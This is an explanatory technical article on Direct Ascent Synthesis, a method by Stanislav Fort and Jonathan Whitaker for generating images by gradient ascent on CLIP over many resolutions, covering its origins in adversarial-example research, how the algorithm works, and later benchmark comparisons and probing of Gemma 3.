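# Direct Ascent Synthesis: Stanislav Fort and Jonathan Whitaker's method for generating images by inverting CLIP

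## Why inverting CLIP usually produces noise, and how the method arose

Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS) generates images using CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI released in January 2021 and trained only to match pictures with captions. Stanislav Fort and Jonathan Whitaker published the method in February 2025 in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. DAS leaves CLIP unchanged and adjusts an image at many resolutions at once until CLIP scores it as a good match for a chosen text. This produces recognisable pictures, whereas the same search over plain pixels produces something closer to television static.

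Fort and Whitaker conclude from this that discriminative models, which are trained to label, match or score inputs, "inherently contain powerful generative capabilities". They add that the result challenges the basic distinction between these models and generative ones, which are trained to produce new samples.

### What CLIP computes

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder, V, takes a picture, and a text encoder, T, takes a piece of text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the CLIP models used here, and this list is the input's embedding. An embedding is easiest to picture as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. To compare two arrows u and v, CLIP uses cosine similarity:

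cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it.

CLIP is trained on batches of captioned images. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) describe the training objective in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* It raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and every other caption in the batch. This objective doesn't reward the encoder for keeping enough information to redraw the image, so the encoder can lose detail that doesn't help to tell captions apart.

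The trained model can classify pictures without further training. A user embeds the picture and a few candidate descriptions, such as "cat" and "bird", and picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

Inversion runs this in the other direction: choose a text p and search for an image x whose embedding points the same way as the text's. The usual tool is gradient ascent on the input. In ordinary training the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Calculus gives, for each colour value in the image, the rate at which the score would rise if that value went up a little. The search nudges every value accordingly, and repeats:

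x ← x + η ∇ₓ cos(V(x), T(p))

where η is the step size. After enough steps the similarity is high. The trouble is what x looks like by then.

### Why the search ends in noise

In these experiments, CLIP takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs an embedding of 512 numbers, a ratio of about 300 to 1. Small changes to any given image can shift the embedding in at most 512 independent directions. There are therefore at least 150,016 independent ways to alter the image that, to a first approximation, leave the embedding unchanged. So an enormous number of images share each embedding, and only a tiny fraction of them are photographs.

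For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, a model outputs only their sum, and the target output is 1. The pictures (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (50, −49) all hit the target exactly. If gradient ascent starts from random values, say (0.9, −0.7), both pixels have the same gradient, so both rise by 0.4 and the search stops at (1.3, −0.3). The random gap of 1.6 between the pixels remains because the output doesn't depend on it. An image optimised against CLIP has at least 150,016 independent ways to keep random content like this.

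Leftover randomness explains only part of the noise, because the changes made by following the gradient also look like noise. *CLIPAG* (2023) compared ordinary CLIP with a copy whose image encoder had gone through adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on images altered to fool the model. It tested both for perceptually aligned gradients, the property that raising a class score makes an image look more like that class to people. Ordinary CLIP did not have the property "at all", while the fine-tuned copy did. This kind of fine-tuning changes the weights but not the number of inputs or outputs, so the 300-to-1 ratio cannot fully explain the noise. The ratio shows that noisy solutions exist, but gradient ascent's tendency to reach them depends on what the network has learned.

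High dimension also makes it easy to raise the score with noise. If each of the image's 150,528 colour values moves by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient magnitudes. That sum can be large even when each magnitude is tiny. Faint, uncoordinated changes to every value are therefore enough to raise the score without forming an eye or a wing, so plain pixel optimisation ends on patterns that look meaningless to a person but score almost perfectly.

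This is the mechanism behind adversarial examples, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described in 2013. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) defines them for images as small perturbations, usually too faint for people to notice, that are added to an image to make a classifier assign it to a class the attacker chose, even though it still plainly shows the original subject. Inverting CLIP from random noise is almost the same computation, except that it starts from noise instead of a photograph and doesn't have to keep the change small. Both follow the gradient of a score, and both end up with patterns that the network responds to but people do not. The static that naive inversion produces can therefore be seen as an adversarial perturbation that hasn't been added to a photograph.

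### Earlier ways of avoiding the noise

The score does not favour natural-looking images, so an inversion method needs something else that does. Most of the history of inversion concerns what researchers have used for this.

In 2014, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi took a network's internal features for a real photograph and searched for an image that reproduced them, with a penalty on roughness. DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google introduced in 2015, maximised a network's responses. Kazemi and colleagues describe it as using two penalties, one on the overall magnitude of the image and one on total variation, the difference between neighbouring pixels. Feature visualisation, which grew out of this work, searches for images that strongly activate a chosen unit to learn what the unit responds to. DeepInversion (2020) added a stricter condition, that the average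 and spread of activity in each layer should match values stored from training. This works only for networks with batch normalisation, and many CLIP encoders are vision transformers, which do not have it.

CLIP allowed any sentence to serve as the target, but optimizing pixels directly was still difficult. In *Attempting to generate images using nothing but CLIP*, a thread on the fast.ai course forum, one participant tried plain gradient descent on pixels and reported that it "sort of works" but falls well short of Stable Diffusion, a purpose-built generator. Someone replied with the fix that hobbyists had settled on in 2021, which was to adjust the input of a separate network that already produces realistic images and use CLIP to score the results. BigSleep and VQGAN+CLIP both worked this way, and the person replying credited them with starting the AI art scene. Because the separately trained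 generator supplies the natural appearance, the pictures are poor evidence about what CLIP alone contains.

Kazemi and colleagues dropped the generator. They maximised

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) + Reg(x)

where A is an augmentation, a random change applied to the image before CLIP scores it, and Reg collects the penalties. Their augmentations were small geometric distortions, colour shifts and added noise. The reasoning is that a real picture of a bird still matches "bird" after a slight shift, whereas a fragile pattern of pixels may not. They scored many altered copies at every step, penalised total variation and overall magnitude, and let the resolution grow during the run, from 64 pixels across to 128 at step 900 and 224 at step 1,800. A prompt for a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals gave an image that shows just that.

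Recognisable images from CLIP without a generator predate DAS by at least a year. Kazemi and colleagues made them to find out what CLIP had learned from its training data. A second CLIP model classified 98 of their 100 inversions of "A successful student in university" as showing a man. Inverting "A beautiful landscape" produced images that a safety filter flagged as sexual. The words closest to that prompt's embedding were harmless ("scenic", "mountains"), but those closest to the finished image's embedding included obscenities. Even a successful inversion therefore only brings the image's embedding close to the text's in direction, and the image can carry associations that the text lacks.

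### Two routes to the same idea

Whitaker came to his part of DAS through practical image-making. He had a small open-source library, imstack, with a code repository dating to 26 March 2022, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. The library's page on PyPI, the standard catalogue of Python packages, describes optimising pixels as "often noisy and slow" because changing one pixel hardly affects the picture. imstack instead stores an image as a stack of layers. By default, the first is 32 pixels across and each later one is twice the size of the one before. The program enlarges and combines the layers to make the image. The optimiser works on the layers, so changing a single number in a coarse layer shifts a whole region, while the fine layers add detail.

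The examples on the page include style transfer and text-to-image generation guided only by CLIP, for the prompt "A watercolor painting of an underwater submarine". Whitaker also used imstack to demonstrate CLIP in *Lesson 5* of a course he taught, and his outline mentions the need for transformations (augmentations). He wrote that there were better ways to do this, but that he had used the approach often enough to make it a proper library.

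Fort came to the method from trying to break CLIP. In January 2021, within about a week of CLIP's release, he wrote a blog post titled *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. With no extra training, CLIP correctly classified 87.37% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes. Fort then altered a photograph step by step, following the gradient towards a wrong class. Fewer than 100 steps typically gave that class a probability above 90%, and the changes were hard to see.

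Fort's second experiment in that post is closer to the later claims about DAS. He took an aeroplane image that he had altered to score as "frog", tested it against a new list of descriptions, and found that CLIP now matched it to "toad". An aeroplane altered towards "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though the effect was much weaker for such loose descriptions. Fort took this as support for the view that the altered image matches the broad concept in CLIP, not just one label. The test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if CLIP places the texts "frog" and "toad" close together, any image moved towards one will usually move towards the other, whatever its pixels contain. It does establish that the attack reaches the part of the embedding space that represents the concept, which is necessary for generating images with the same gradients.

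Two months later, in *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted handwritten labels onto the photographs. When each label was correct, CLIP classified all 10,000 test images correctly, but a faint change to the pixels could still make it choose any class he wanted.

Fort moved from attacking models to generating images in 2024, in his paper with Balaji Lakshminarayanan on defending against such attacks, written when both were at Google DeepMind. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, Fort wrote that he had spent several months on adversarial attacks "from the ground up", inspired by biology. The eye jitters constantly, and its resolution falls off away from the centre, so the brain never judges a single sharp frame. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitated this by training a classifier on several shifted, noisy copies of each image at different resolutions.

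Fort and Lakshminarayanan then used the same decomposition for attacks, writing the perturbation as a sum of components at different resolutions. The perturbations no longer looked like noise, and people could recognize what they showed. Without a starting photograph, the same kind of attack on an ordinary pretrained classifier or on CLIP could generate pictures. They list image generation fourth among their contributions and call it a "byproduct".

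A commenter under Fort's LessWrong post noticed that the attack on CLIP closely resembled VQGAN+CLIP. Both increase the cosine similarity between a fixed text embedding and the embedding of an image, averaged over random shifts. VQGAN+CLIP also penalises the size of the change, which amounts to searching within a limited distance of the starting point, as an attacker does. However, VQGAN+CLIP adjusts a generator's internal code, while the attack adjusts the image itself. The commenter also suggested that a popular trick of 2021, giving CLIP only a random rectangle of the picture, may have had some of the same effect as using multiple resolutions, by forcing the search to build large structures instead of an even texture.

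Most of the parts of DAS existed before the 2025 paper. Whitaker had already built images from a stack of resolutions and used CLIP to score them, and *Direct Ascent Synthesis* credits his 2022 project as an independent origin of the idea. Fort had used the same decomposition in his work on attacks and had a theory of why it should matter. The 2025 paper took image generation, a byproduct of Fort's work on attacks, as its main subject. It added a range of resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224, a set of applications, and the general claim about discriminative models.

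Fort signed the Direct Ascent Synthesis paper as an independent researcher, and Whitaker as a member of Answer.AI, a research lab. Fort's biography lists earlier work at Google DeepMind, at Stability AI, where he led the language model team, and on Anthropic's alignment team. He has since moved to computer security, and by October 2025 he was founder and chief scientist of Aisle, whose AI system searches software for vulnerabilities, according to his byline on *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*. Other researchers have continued to work on inversion. *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, also produces images from CLIP without a trained generator. It replaces the stack of resolutions with a small network that represents the image and keeps coarse and fine frequencies in different layers.

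## How the method works and what the authors' own images show

Like plain inversion, DAS uses gradient ascent on CLIP's score. It adjusts a stack of components at different resolutions rather than pixels, and it scores many randomly altered copies of their sum with several CLIP models, rather than one image with one model.

### One step of the algorithm

The stack has 224 components, P₁ to P₂₂₄. Component P_r is a grid of r by r cells with three colour values in each cell. P₁ is therefore a single colour for the whole picture, P₂ has four cells, and P₂₂₄ has one cell for every pixel of a 224×224 image. To build the image, the program enlarges every component to full size, adds them together and passes the sum through the function tanh:

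I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ enlarge(P_r) ), r = 1, 2, …, 224

tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, so every colour value ends up between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), whatever the components contain. If all the components are zero, the image is plain grey. The curve also flattens towards the ends. Once the sum for a pixel reaches 2, its colour stands at 0.98 and responds to further changes about 14 times more weakly than it did at grey, which keeps large updates from running away.

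Next the program makes 32 copies of the image. It shifts each one by a random amount, up to 56 pixels in each direction, and adds random noise to its colour values. To leave room for the shifts, the canvas measures 336 by 336 pixels, which is 224 plus 56 on either side. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* doesn't say how components of at most 224×224 fill the larger canvas. Presumably the program stretches them all to 336.

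Three CLIP models then score every copy against the prompt p, and the program averages the results:

S = (1/3) Σₘ (1/32) Σₖ cos( Vₘ(Aₖ(I)), Tₘ(p) )

Here m numbers the models and k the copies, and Aₖ is the random alteration that produces copy k. Finally, every component takes a step up the gradient of this average at the same time:

P_r ← P_r + 0.2 ∇S, with the gradient taken with respect to P_r

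The published settings repeat this 100 times at a learning rate of 0.2, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simple optimiser. Generating one image therefore takes 100 × 32 × 3 = 9,600 scored views, each with a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient. By comparison, classifying a photograph with CLIP takes one forward pass through the image encoder. In the 2024 version, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used 300 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.005 and gradually decreased.

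### What the shifts, the noise and the extra models do

Like the augmentations that Kazemi and colleagues used, the shifts and noise suppress fragile pixel patterns. The gradients from the 32 copies partly cancel for such patterns and add up for features that still work after a shift. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert had already described this technique in *Feature Visualization* (2017), where they call it "transformation robustness" and report that even small random transformations are very effective.

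They also suggest that some of the high-frequency noise comes from layers that sample their input at regular intervals. Many image networks contain such layers, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The pattern has a fixed position relative to the network's input, so random shifts should smear it out. Vision transformers cut their input into a fixed grid of square patches, so the same reasoning plausibly applies to them.

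Averaging over three models works in a similar way, because a pattern that exploits a quirk of one model may have no effect on the other two. It doesn't exclude every such pattern, however. As Fort and Lakshminarayanan note, adversarial examples made for one network often fool others "to a surprising degree".

### Weighted and negative prompts

A user can give several prompts, each with its own weight wⱼ, and DAS then maximises

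Σⱼ wⱼ cos( V(x), T(pⱼ) )

The method moves the image towards descriptions with positive weights and away from those with negative weights. Scaling each prompt's embedding to length 1 and adding them with these weights gives a single target vector. Because cosine similarity ignores length, the weighted sum of similarities depends only on the angle between the image's embedding and this target. The target need not be the embedding of any actual sentence.

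*Direct Ascent Synthesis* uses a negative prompt to suppress written text. Fort's experiment with handwritten labels showed that CLIP responds to words in a picture as well as to objects, so writing "lighthouse" across an image can raise its score for a lighthouse prompt. The same problem appears in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026), a paper Fort co-wrote, which applied DAS to Gemma 3, a Google language model that also accepts images. Many of the resulting images contained words describing the target concept and no picture of it.

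A painted word and a painted lighthouse can both score well with CLIP. The user's negative prompt favours the lighthouse, which affects how much of the picture to credit to CLIP.

### Why the stack matters although it excludes no image

The number of free values in the stack is

3 × (1² + 2² + … + 224²) = 11,314,800

for an image of 150,528 colour values. DAS thus has about 75 times as many numbers to adjust as plain pixel optimisation. It also rules nothing out. In the 2024 version, where the image and the largest component are both 224×224, that component alone can draw any pattern of static. (If the 2025 version does stretch its components to 336 pixels, it loses only the very finest detail.) A method that can draw every noisy image, with the same score as its goal, might be expected to end in noise as well.

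The stack changes how fast the search moves in each direction. A row of four pixels illustrates this, if we enlarge components by simple copying and ignore the slope of tanh. The row is the sum of a component of size 4 (values a₁ to a₄) and a component of size 1 (a single value b), so pixel i has the value aᵢ + b.

Suppose the score's gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), so brightening any pixel raises the score. Each aᵢ goes up by one step. The value b affects all four pixels, so its gradient is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and it goes up by four steps. Each pixel is the sum of its aᵢ and b, so it goes up by five steps.

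If the gradient instead alternates, (1, −1, 1, −1), each aᵢ moves one step up or down. The gradient for b is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so b doesn't change and each pixel moves only one step. The uniform pattern therefore grows five times as fast, although both patterns have equally strong gradients at every pixel. Adding a component of size 2 gives a finer ranking. The uniform pattern then moves each pixel seven steps, a pattern that is bright on the left and dark on the right, (1, 1, −1, −1), moves it three, and the alternating one still moves it one.

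In general, if the matrix Uᵣ does the enlarging for component r, a step of plain pixel ascent changes the image by ηg, where g is the gradient at the pixels and η is the step size. A step of DAS changes it by

η Σᵣ Uᵣ Uᵣᵀ g

again without the tanh slope. The transposed matrix adds up the gradient over the pixels that a cell covers, and Uᵣ spreads the result back over them. This is Whitaker's point about the coarse and fine layers of imstack, written as algebra.

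In optimisation theory, such a change is called preconditioning. According to *Feature Visualization*, it alters which direction is steepest and how fast the search moves in each direction, without changing the best solutions. When there are many solutions, this can determine which one the search reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains this using basins of attraction, the regions from which a search leads to a given solution. A new parameterisation makes some basins larger and others smaller. DAS starts from grey and builds broad shapes quickly and fine texture slowly, so it can reach a high score with large structures in place before static builds up.

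Fort and Lakshminarayanan remark that the optimiser could use only the full-size component but ends up changing all of them. This is not very surprising, because gradient ascent moves every component that has a non-zero gradient, and the gradient for each coarse cell combines contributions from thousands of pixels.

None of this explains why the broad shapes look like a cathedral or a boat, because preconditioning favours smooth images in general, and most smooth images are meaningless blurs. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* offers no complete theory of why the method works.

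The full set of 224 resolutions doesn't seem essential. For images of 448 by 448 pixels, Wybitul and colleagues used only 23 components, from 448 down to 8 at intervals of 20. They took 600 steps with 8 copies per step, and many of the results were still recognisable.

### The 1/f² spectrum

In photographs, power is roughly proportional to the inverse square of spatial frequency, so broad variations in brightness are much stronger than fine ones. On logarithmic axes, this gives a line with a slope of about −2. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* reports a slope near −2 for its images and presents this as a sign that they keep natural image statistics. The 2024 paper made the same observation, although one of its captions calls the spectrum "white-noise-like". That is probably a slip, since white noise has a slope of zero and the main text describes the spectrum as very similar to that of natural images.

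How much of this comes from CLIP? The update rule allows a rough estimate. A cell of P_r covers about (224/r)² pixels, so any pattern coarse enough for P_r to draw gets a boost of about that size from it. A pattern with f light-and-dark cycles across the picture needs at least two cells per cycle, so the components from r = 2f upwards can draw it. Their combined boost is

Σ (224/r)² ≈ 224² / (2f), summing from r = 2f to 224, for f well below 112

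The sum is about 2,300 for 10 cycles and about 1,000 for 20 cycles, so doubling the frequency roughly halves the boost. Because power is the square of amplitude, the stack would turn even a gradient of pure static, equally strong at every frequency, into an image whose power falls approximately as 1/f².

In their 2024 paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan report a result that fits this estimate. For an image made from the prompt "a photo of a nuclear explosion", the values in P_r shrink roughly in proportion to 1/r. Random, unrelated gradients would give the same pattern, because the sum of (224/r)² independent values has a typical size proportional to 224/r.

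The natural-looking spectrum is therefore poor evidence that CLIP has learned what images look like, since the stack would produce a similar spectrum from a gradient with no content. The spectrum is also a poor guide to whether a picture is recognisable, because it measures how strong each wave is but not where its crests fall. Moving the crests in a photograph at random leaves its spectrum unchanged but makes it look like a patch of cloud.

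### Which part of the method does the work

Both papers include an ablation, a comparison that adds the parts of a method one at a time. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the prompt "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". Optimising only the full-size component produced complete noise. Adding random noise at each step made faint structure visible, and adding random shifts as well brought out the shapes of Cambridge buildings. They added the remaining resolutions last, which made the picture fully recognisable. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* shows a similar series, which starts with pixels alone, then adds noise, shifts and ensembling (averaging over several CLIP models), and finally all the resolutions, which produce the best image.

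These comparisons suggest a smaller role for the stack than the 2025 abstract does, which credits the quality of the images to splitting the search across scales. In the 2024 series, the buildings appeared before any coarse component was in use. The resolutions were also added last, so none of the four images shows what the stack does without noise and shifts. Either the stack or the noise and shifts might produce most of the improvement alone, with the other refining the result, or the stack might not work at all without the shifts. Both series consist of pictures without scores, so the size of each improvement can only be judged by eye.

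### Images from ordinary classifiers

The 2024 paper also includes images generated from seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. These images are better evidence than the CLIP pictures for the claim about discriminative models in general, because CLIP learned from captions, which can describe a scene in some detail, whereas an ImageNet classifier learns only which of the 1,000 labels applies.

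Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the cosine score with the usual training loss for a chosen class and optimised against all seven networks together. They took 50 steps, with shifts of up to 5 pixels and noise of strength 0.6 on the 0-to-1 colour scale. The eight images they show resemble their classes. They asked GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, two commercial chatbots, what the images showed, and the answers were right for all eight.

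Gradually moving the target probability from "geyser" to "lakeside" produced a series of blends, including a geyser behind trees at the edge of a lake. This suggests that the classifiers' gradients can combine two concepts in one scene, since looking up memorised photographs would not obviously produce such an image.

The chatbot test is weaker evidence than its result of eight out of eight suggests. In the same paper, GPT-4 reported a cannon when given an image of a sea turtle altered with a multi-resolution perturbation. A chatbot's answer can therefore match the attack's target even when the original subject is still in the image, so the test can't replace asking people.

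### Editing, reconstruction and other uses

Most of the other demonstrations keep the algorithm and change either the starting image or the target. To edit a picture, the search starts from a photograph or painting instead of grey and changes it to match a new description. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with a painting of Isaac Newton and used the names of Albert Einstein, Queen Elizabeth and Nikola Tesla as targets. Each time, the face changed to the new person's and most of the painting stayed the same. An ordinary adversarial attack on the same painting would have raised the same score with changes too small to see.

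For reconstruction, the target is the embedding of a real image instead of a text, which makes it a direct test of what CLIP keeps. If the new picture shows the same subject, the embedding carries information about that subject. But the embedding is far too small to specify every colour value, so much of the fine detail must come from the search, and a convincing texture does not prove that CLIP stored it.

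*Direct Ascent Synthesis* also shows pictures of flags and examples of inpainting (filling in a missing part of an image) and style transfer (redrawing an image in another style). Style transfer adds little to the argument about hidden abilities, because researchers had been doing it with ordinary classifiers for years. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) opens by observing that networks trained to classify images have a "surprising" capacity to generate them.

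### What selected pictures can establish

The pictures show that DAS can produce recognisable images without a trained generator. The stack, the shifts and the noise contain no information about Cambridge or Einstein, so when a building or face appears, the information about its shape must have come from the weights of the models that scored it. One good picture is enough to show this, even if the authors discarded many bad ones.

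The claim that discriminative models hold "powerful" generative capabilities depends on how often the method succeeds, on what range of prompts, and how its results compare with those of other generators. A page of chosen examples would look the same whether one run in twenty came out well or all twenty did. The paper includes repeated generations from the same prompt, which makes a single lucky run a less likely explanation, but these still cover only selected prompts. The authors could also improve a picture by hand through their choice of prompts, prompt weights and the three CLIP models.

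In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that quality varies from run to run, and that some CLIP models work badly for reasons they don't know. Wybitul and colleagues had similar trouble with Gemma 3. Their results were sensitive to the settings, and the learning rate they chose was almost four times higher for some layers than for others. They also say that GPT-5 recognised many images that people would not easily recognise.

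Of these admissions, the unexplained failures of some CLIP models are the hardest to reconcile with the general claim. All CLIP models learn to match images with captions, so if that training were enough to create a usable generative ability, the method should work at least roughly on all of them. Perhaps the ability depends on something else, such as the architecture or the training data. Or perhaps the weaker models have it too, and 100 steps with settings tuned on other models fail to bring it out. We can't tell which from the failures alone. Wybitul and colleagues point out about their own experiments that a recognisable image is evidence that the information is there, but a bad image may only mean that the optimisation failed.

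## What later measurements say about hidden generative ability

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* claims that CLIP's embedding holds enough visual information to steer an image towards a described subject, and the paper's pictures establish this for some subjects. It also makes a much stronger claim, that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". On this view, discriminative and generative models may learn much the same representations and differ mainly in how people use them. Whether the stronger claim holds depends on how the images score on thousands of prompts that nobody picked by hand, whether the method works on other models, and how much of each picture comes from the model.

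### Scores on 10,000 captions

In *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder*, Antonio D'Orazio and colleagues ran DAS and their own method on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, and evaluated the results with three metrics.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns every image into a list of features. Each set then has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together, and

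FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr( Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½ )

where g stands for generated and r for real. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. FID ignores the prompts, so shuffling the captions would not change it.

Inception Score (IS) uses the same classifier but no real images:

IS = exp( average over x of KL( P(y|x) ‖ P(y) ) )

P(y|x) is the classifier's set of label probabilities for one image, P(y) is the average of those probabilities over all the images, and KL measures how much P(y|x) differs from P(y). The score is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary across the set.

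CLIP similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of an image and its caption, here multiplied by 100. Inversion methods maximise it directly, so their scores mostly measure how well the optimisation worked.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP similarity | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with penalties, one CLIP model | 140.1 | 61.4 | 4.8 |
| DAS, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 22.7 | 5.7 |
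| DAS, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| Coarse-to-fine network, no retrieved photographs | 92.7 | 46.9 | 9.5 |
| Coarse-to-fine network, with retrieved photographs | 72.5 | 38.6 | 9.5 |
| GLIDE, a trained generator | 12.2 | – | – |

OpenAI trained GLIDE to generate images from text and published it in 2021. Its score here matches the one in its own paper, so the two methods were probably tested under somewhat different conditions, but a tenfold gap in FID is too large for that to explain. DAS makes recognisable pictures, but across ordinary captions their statistics are far from those of photographs.

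The table also shows that using three CLIP models instead of one cut FID by a quarter and raised the Inception Score by almost half. This conflicts with the remark in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that three models improve quality only "marginally" and one is enough.

The method of Kazemi and colleagues, in the first row, shows that a high CLIP score does not mean a good image. It has by far the highest CLIP similarity in the table, but also the lowest Inception Score and the second-worst FID. Its CLIP similarity of 61.4 is about twice what real photographs and their captions typically score, which is around 30. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the target embedding.

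The small network in their own method takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. The search adjusts the network's weights, first in the layers that control broad shapes and then in those that control detail. CLIP stays unchanged, as in DAS.

The full version also relies heavily on real photographs. It searches LAION Aesthetics, a large set of captioned web images, for the caption closest to the prompt, and starts from a blurred copy of that image. It uses 256 similar image–caption pairs to rotate the text's embedding towards the region where image embeddings lie, and it pulls the result towards the embeddings of eight similar photographs. Its FID of 72.5 therefore depends on these images as well as on CLIP. The plain version uses none of them and starts from random weights, so its FID of 92.7 is the fairer comparison with DAS.

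### How far to trust the comparison

A competing team ran this benchmark, and it had more reason to tune its own method than DAS. The paper's headline result, half the FID of DAS and nearly double the Inception Score, is a comparison with DAS using one model. Compared with DAS using three models, as Fort and Whitaker did, FID is 40% lower and the Inception Score is 14% higher. On Flickr30k, a second set of captioned photographs, the plain version of the new method has a lower Inception Score than three-model DAS (6.6 against 7.1), although D'Orazio and colleagues state that it beats DAS on every metric.

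One-model DAS has a CLIP similarity of 38.1 on Flickr30k but only 22.7 on MS-COCO, which looks odd because both sets consist of everyday photographs with plain captions. DAS directly raises CLIP similarity, so its images shouldn't score below ordinary photographs. Perhaps the MS-COCO run went wrong, or the settings were a poor fit. Its FID of 161.8 therefore deserves less trust than the 121.6 on Flickr30k.

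The same team generated several images from one fixed prompt and measured how much the pixels varied between them. The variance was 0.0060 for DAS and 0.0447 for the team's own method, or typical spreads of about 0.08 and 0.21 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Low variety is expected from DAS because it starts from the same grey every time, and only the random shifts and noise differ between runs. Fort and Whitaker's evidence for diversity is four images for each of two prompts. However, the team's comparison used only one prompt, and pixel variance is a crude measure of variety. Pure static, with every value drawn evenly between 0 and 1, would have a variance of 0.083, higher than either method.

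*Direct Ascent Synthesis* says DAS needs "only seconds of computation" on one graphics card. Three-model DAS took about 45 seconds per image on an RTX A6000, a professional card. On an RTX 4060, a consumer card, it took 86 seconds, compared with 19 for GLIDE. DAS avoids training a generator, but each image takes longer to generate. It also depends on a trained CLIP model, and OpenAI trained its CLIP on 400 million captioned images.

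### Using DAS to probe Gemma 3

Wybitul and colleagues applied DAS to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, to find out how early in the model a word and a picture of the same thing come to have similar representations.

For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the model's internal activity at a chosen layer and subtracted the average activity for 100 other words. DAS then searched for an image that produced activity similar to this difference at the same layer. GPT-5, which had no part in the search, gave ten answers about what each image showed, and a smaller model graded the answers.

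The tests covered over 100 concepts at seven layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about 70% of the seasons, half or slightly more of the animals, about half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It recognised almost none of the famous people or nationalities at any layer.

Those rates depend on a hint, because GPT-5 was given a question that named the category, such as which animal was in the image. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognisable, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5. Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain the rates with hints, because most categories have dozens of possible answers. That argument works for animals but is much weaker for seasons, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The samples are also small, with ten animals and four seasons. Some successes without hints, particularly for objects and cities, came from images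 with the answer written in them.

At layers 15 and 20, recognition dropped to nearly zero in almost every category where it had been high. A side experiment suggests that Gemma still holds some visual information there. Wybitul and colleagues compared the targets for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of static. In these middle layers, both targets were closer to the static than to any of the photographs, so maximising similarity would not necessarily lead a search towards fruit. When they used the best-matching patch of each image instead of the average over patches, the right fruit still scored higher, so the averaged score had failed to capture information that was present. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, had no such drop, though they tested it only on animals. The near-zero rate for famous people may likewise come from the search or the way the target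 was built, and not from Gemma.

The positive results extend DAS beyond CLIP, but only to a similar model. Gemma's image encoder is a version of SigLIP, which was trained to match images with captions much as CLIP was, and it stayed frozen while Gemma was trained to use it. The study is therefore good evidence about close relatives of CLIP but provides little evidence about discriminative models in general.

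### What CLIP's score leaves out

How much of a DAS picture comes from the model? There is a fairly exact answer in theory. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, set out what CLIP's training objective makes the similarity score estimate. For an image x and a text t,

P(x|t) / P(x) = exp( a · cos(V(x), T(t)) ) / Z(t)

where a is a scaling factor close to 100 and Z(t) depends only on the text. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

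log P(x|t) = a · cos(V(x), T(t)) + log P(x) − log Z(t)

The left side, the probability of this image given this text, is what a text-to-image generator needs. CLIP supplies the cosine term but not log P(x), which measures how plausible x is as an image regardless of the text. In DAS, the stack of resolutions, the shifts and the noise stand in for that missing term. They favour smooth images that survive small changes, which is a very crude description of what photographs look like.

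The equation holds only for an ideally trained model, and only on images like those in its training data. CLIP learned from web pictures, not from static optimised against it, so its training did not constrain its scores for such images. If the equation did hold here, going from a similarity of 36.9 (three-model DAS) to 61.4 (the pixel method) would multiply the ratio by e^24.5, or about 40 billion, even though FID gets worse.

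The formula also explains some familiar faults. By Bayes' rule, the same ratio equals P(t|x) / P(t), so the score is higher for images that make the caption easier to guess. A picture with "castle" written across it, or with three castles in it, makes the caption easier to guess than an ordinary photograph of one castle does.

Kazemi and colleagues helped separate the model's contribution from the search's by keeping the search the same and changing the model. They inverted CLIP models with the same architecture, trained on 12 million, 15 million and 400 million captioned images. The models trained on the two smaller datasets produced poor pictures, and the one trained on the largest produced much better ones. The datasets differ in content as well as size, and the paper shows the improvement in a figure without measuring it. But the penalties were identical, so the improvement must have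 come from the weights.

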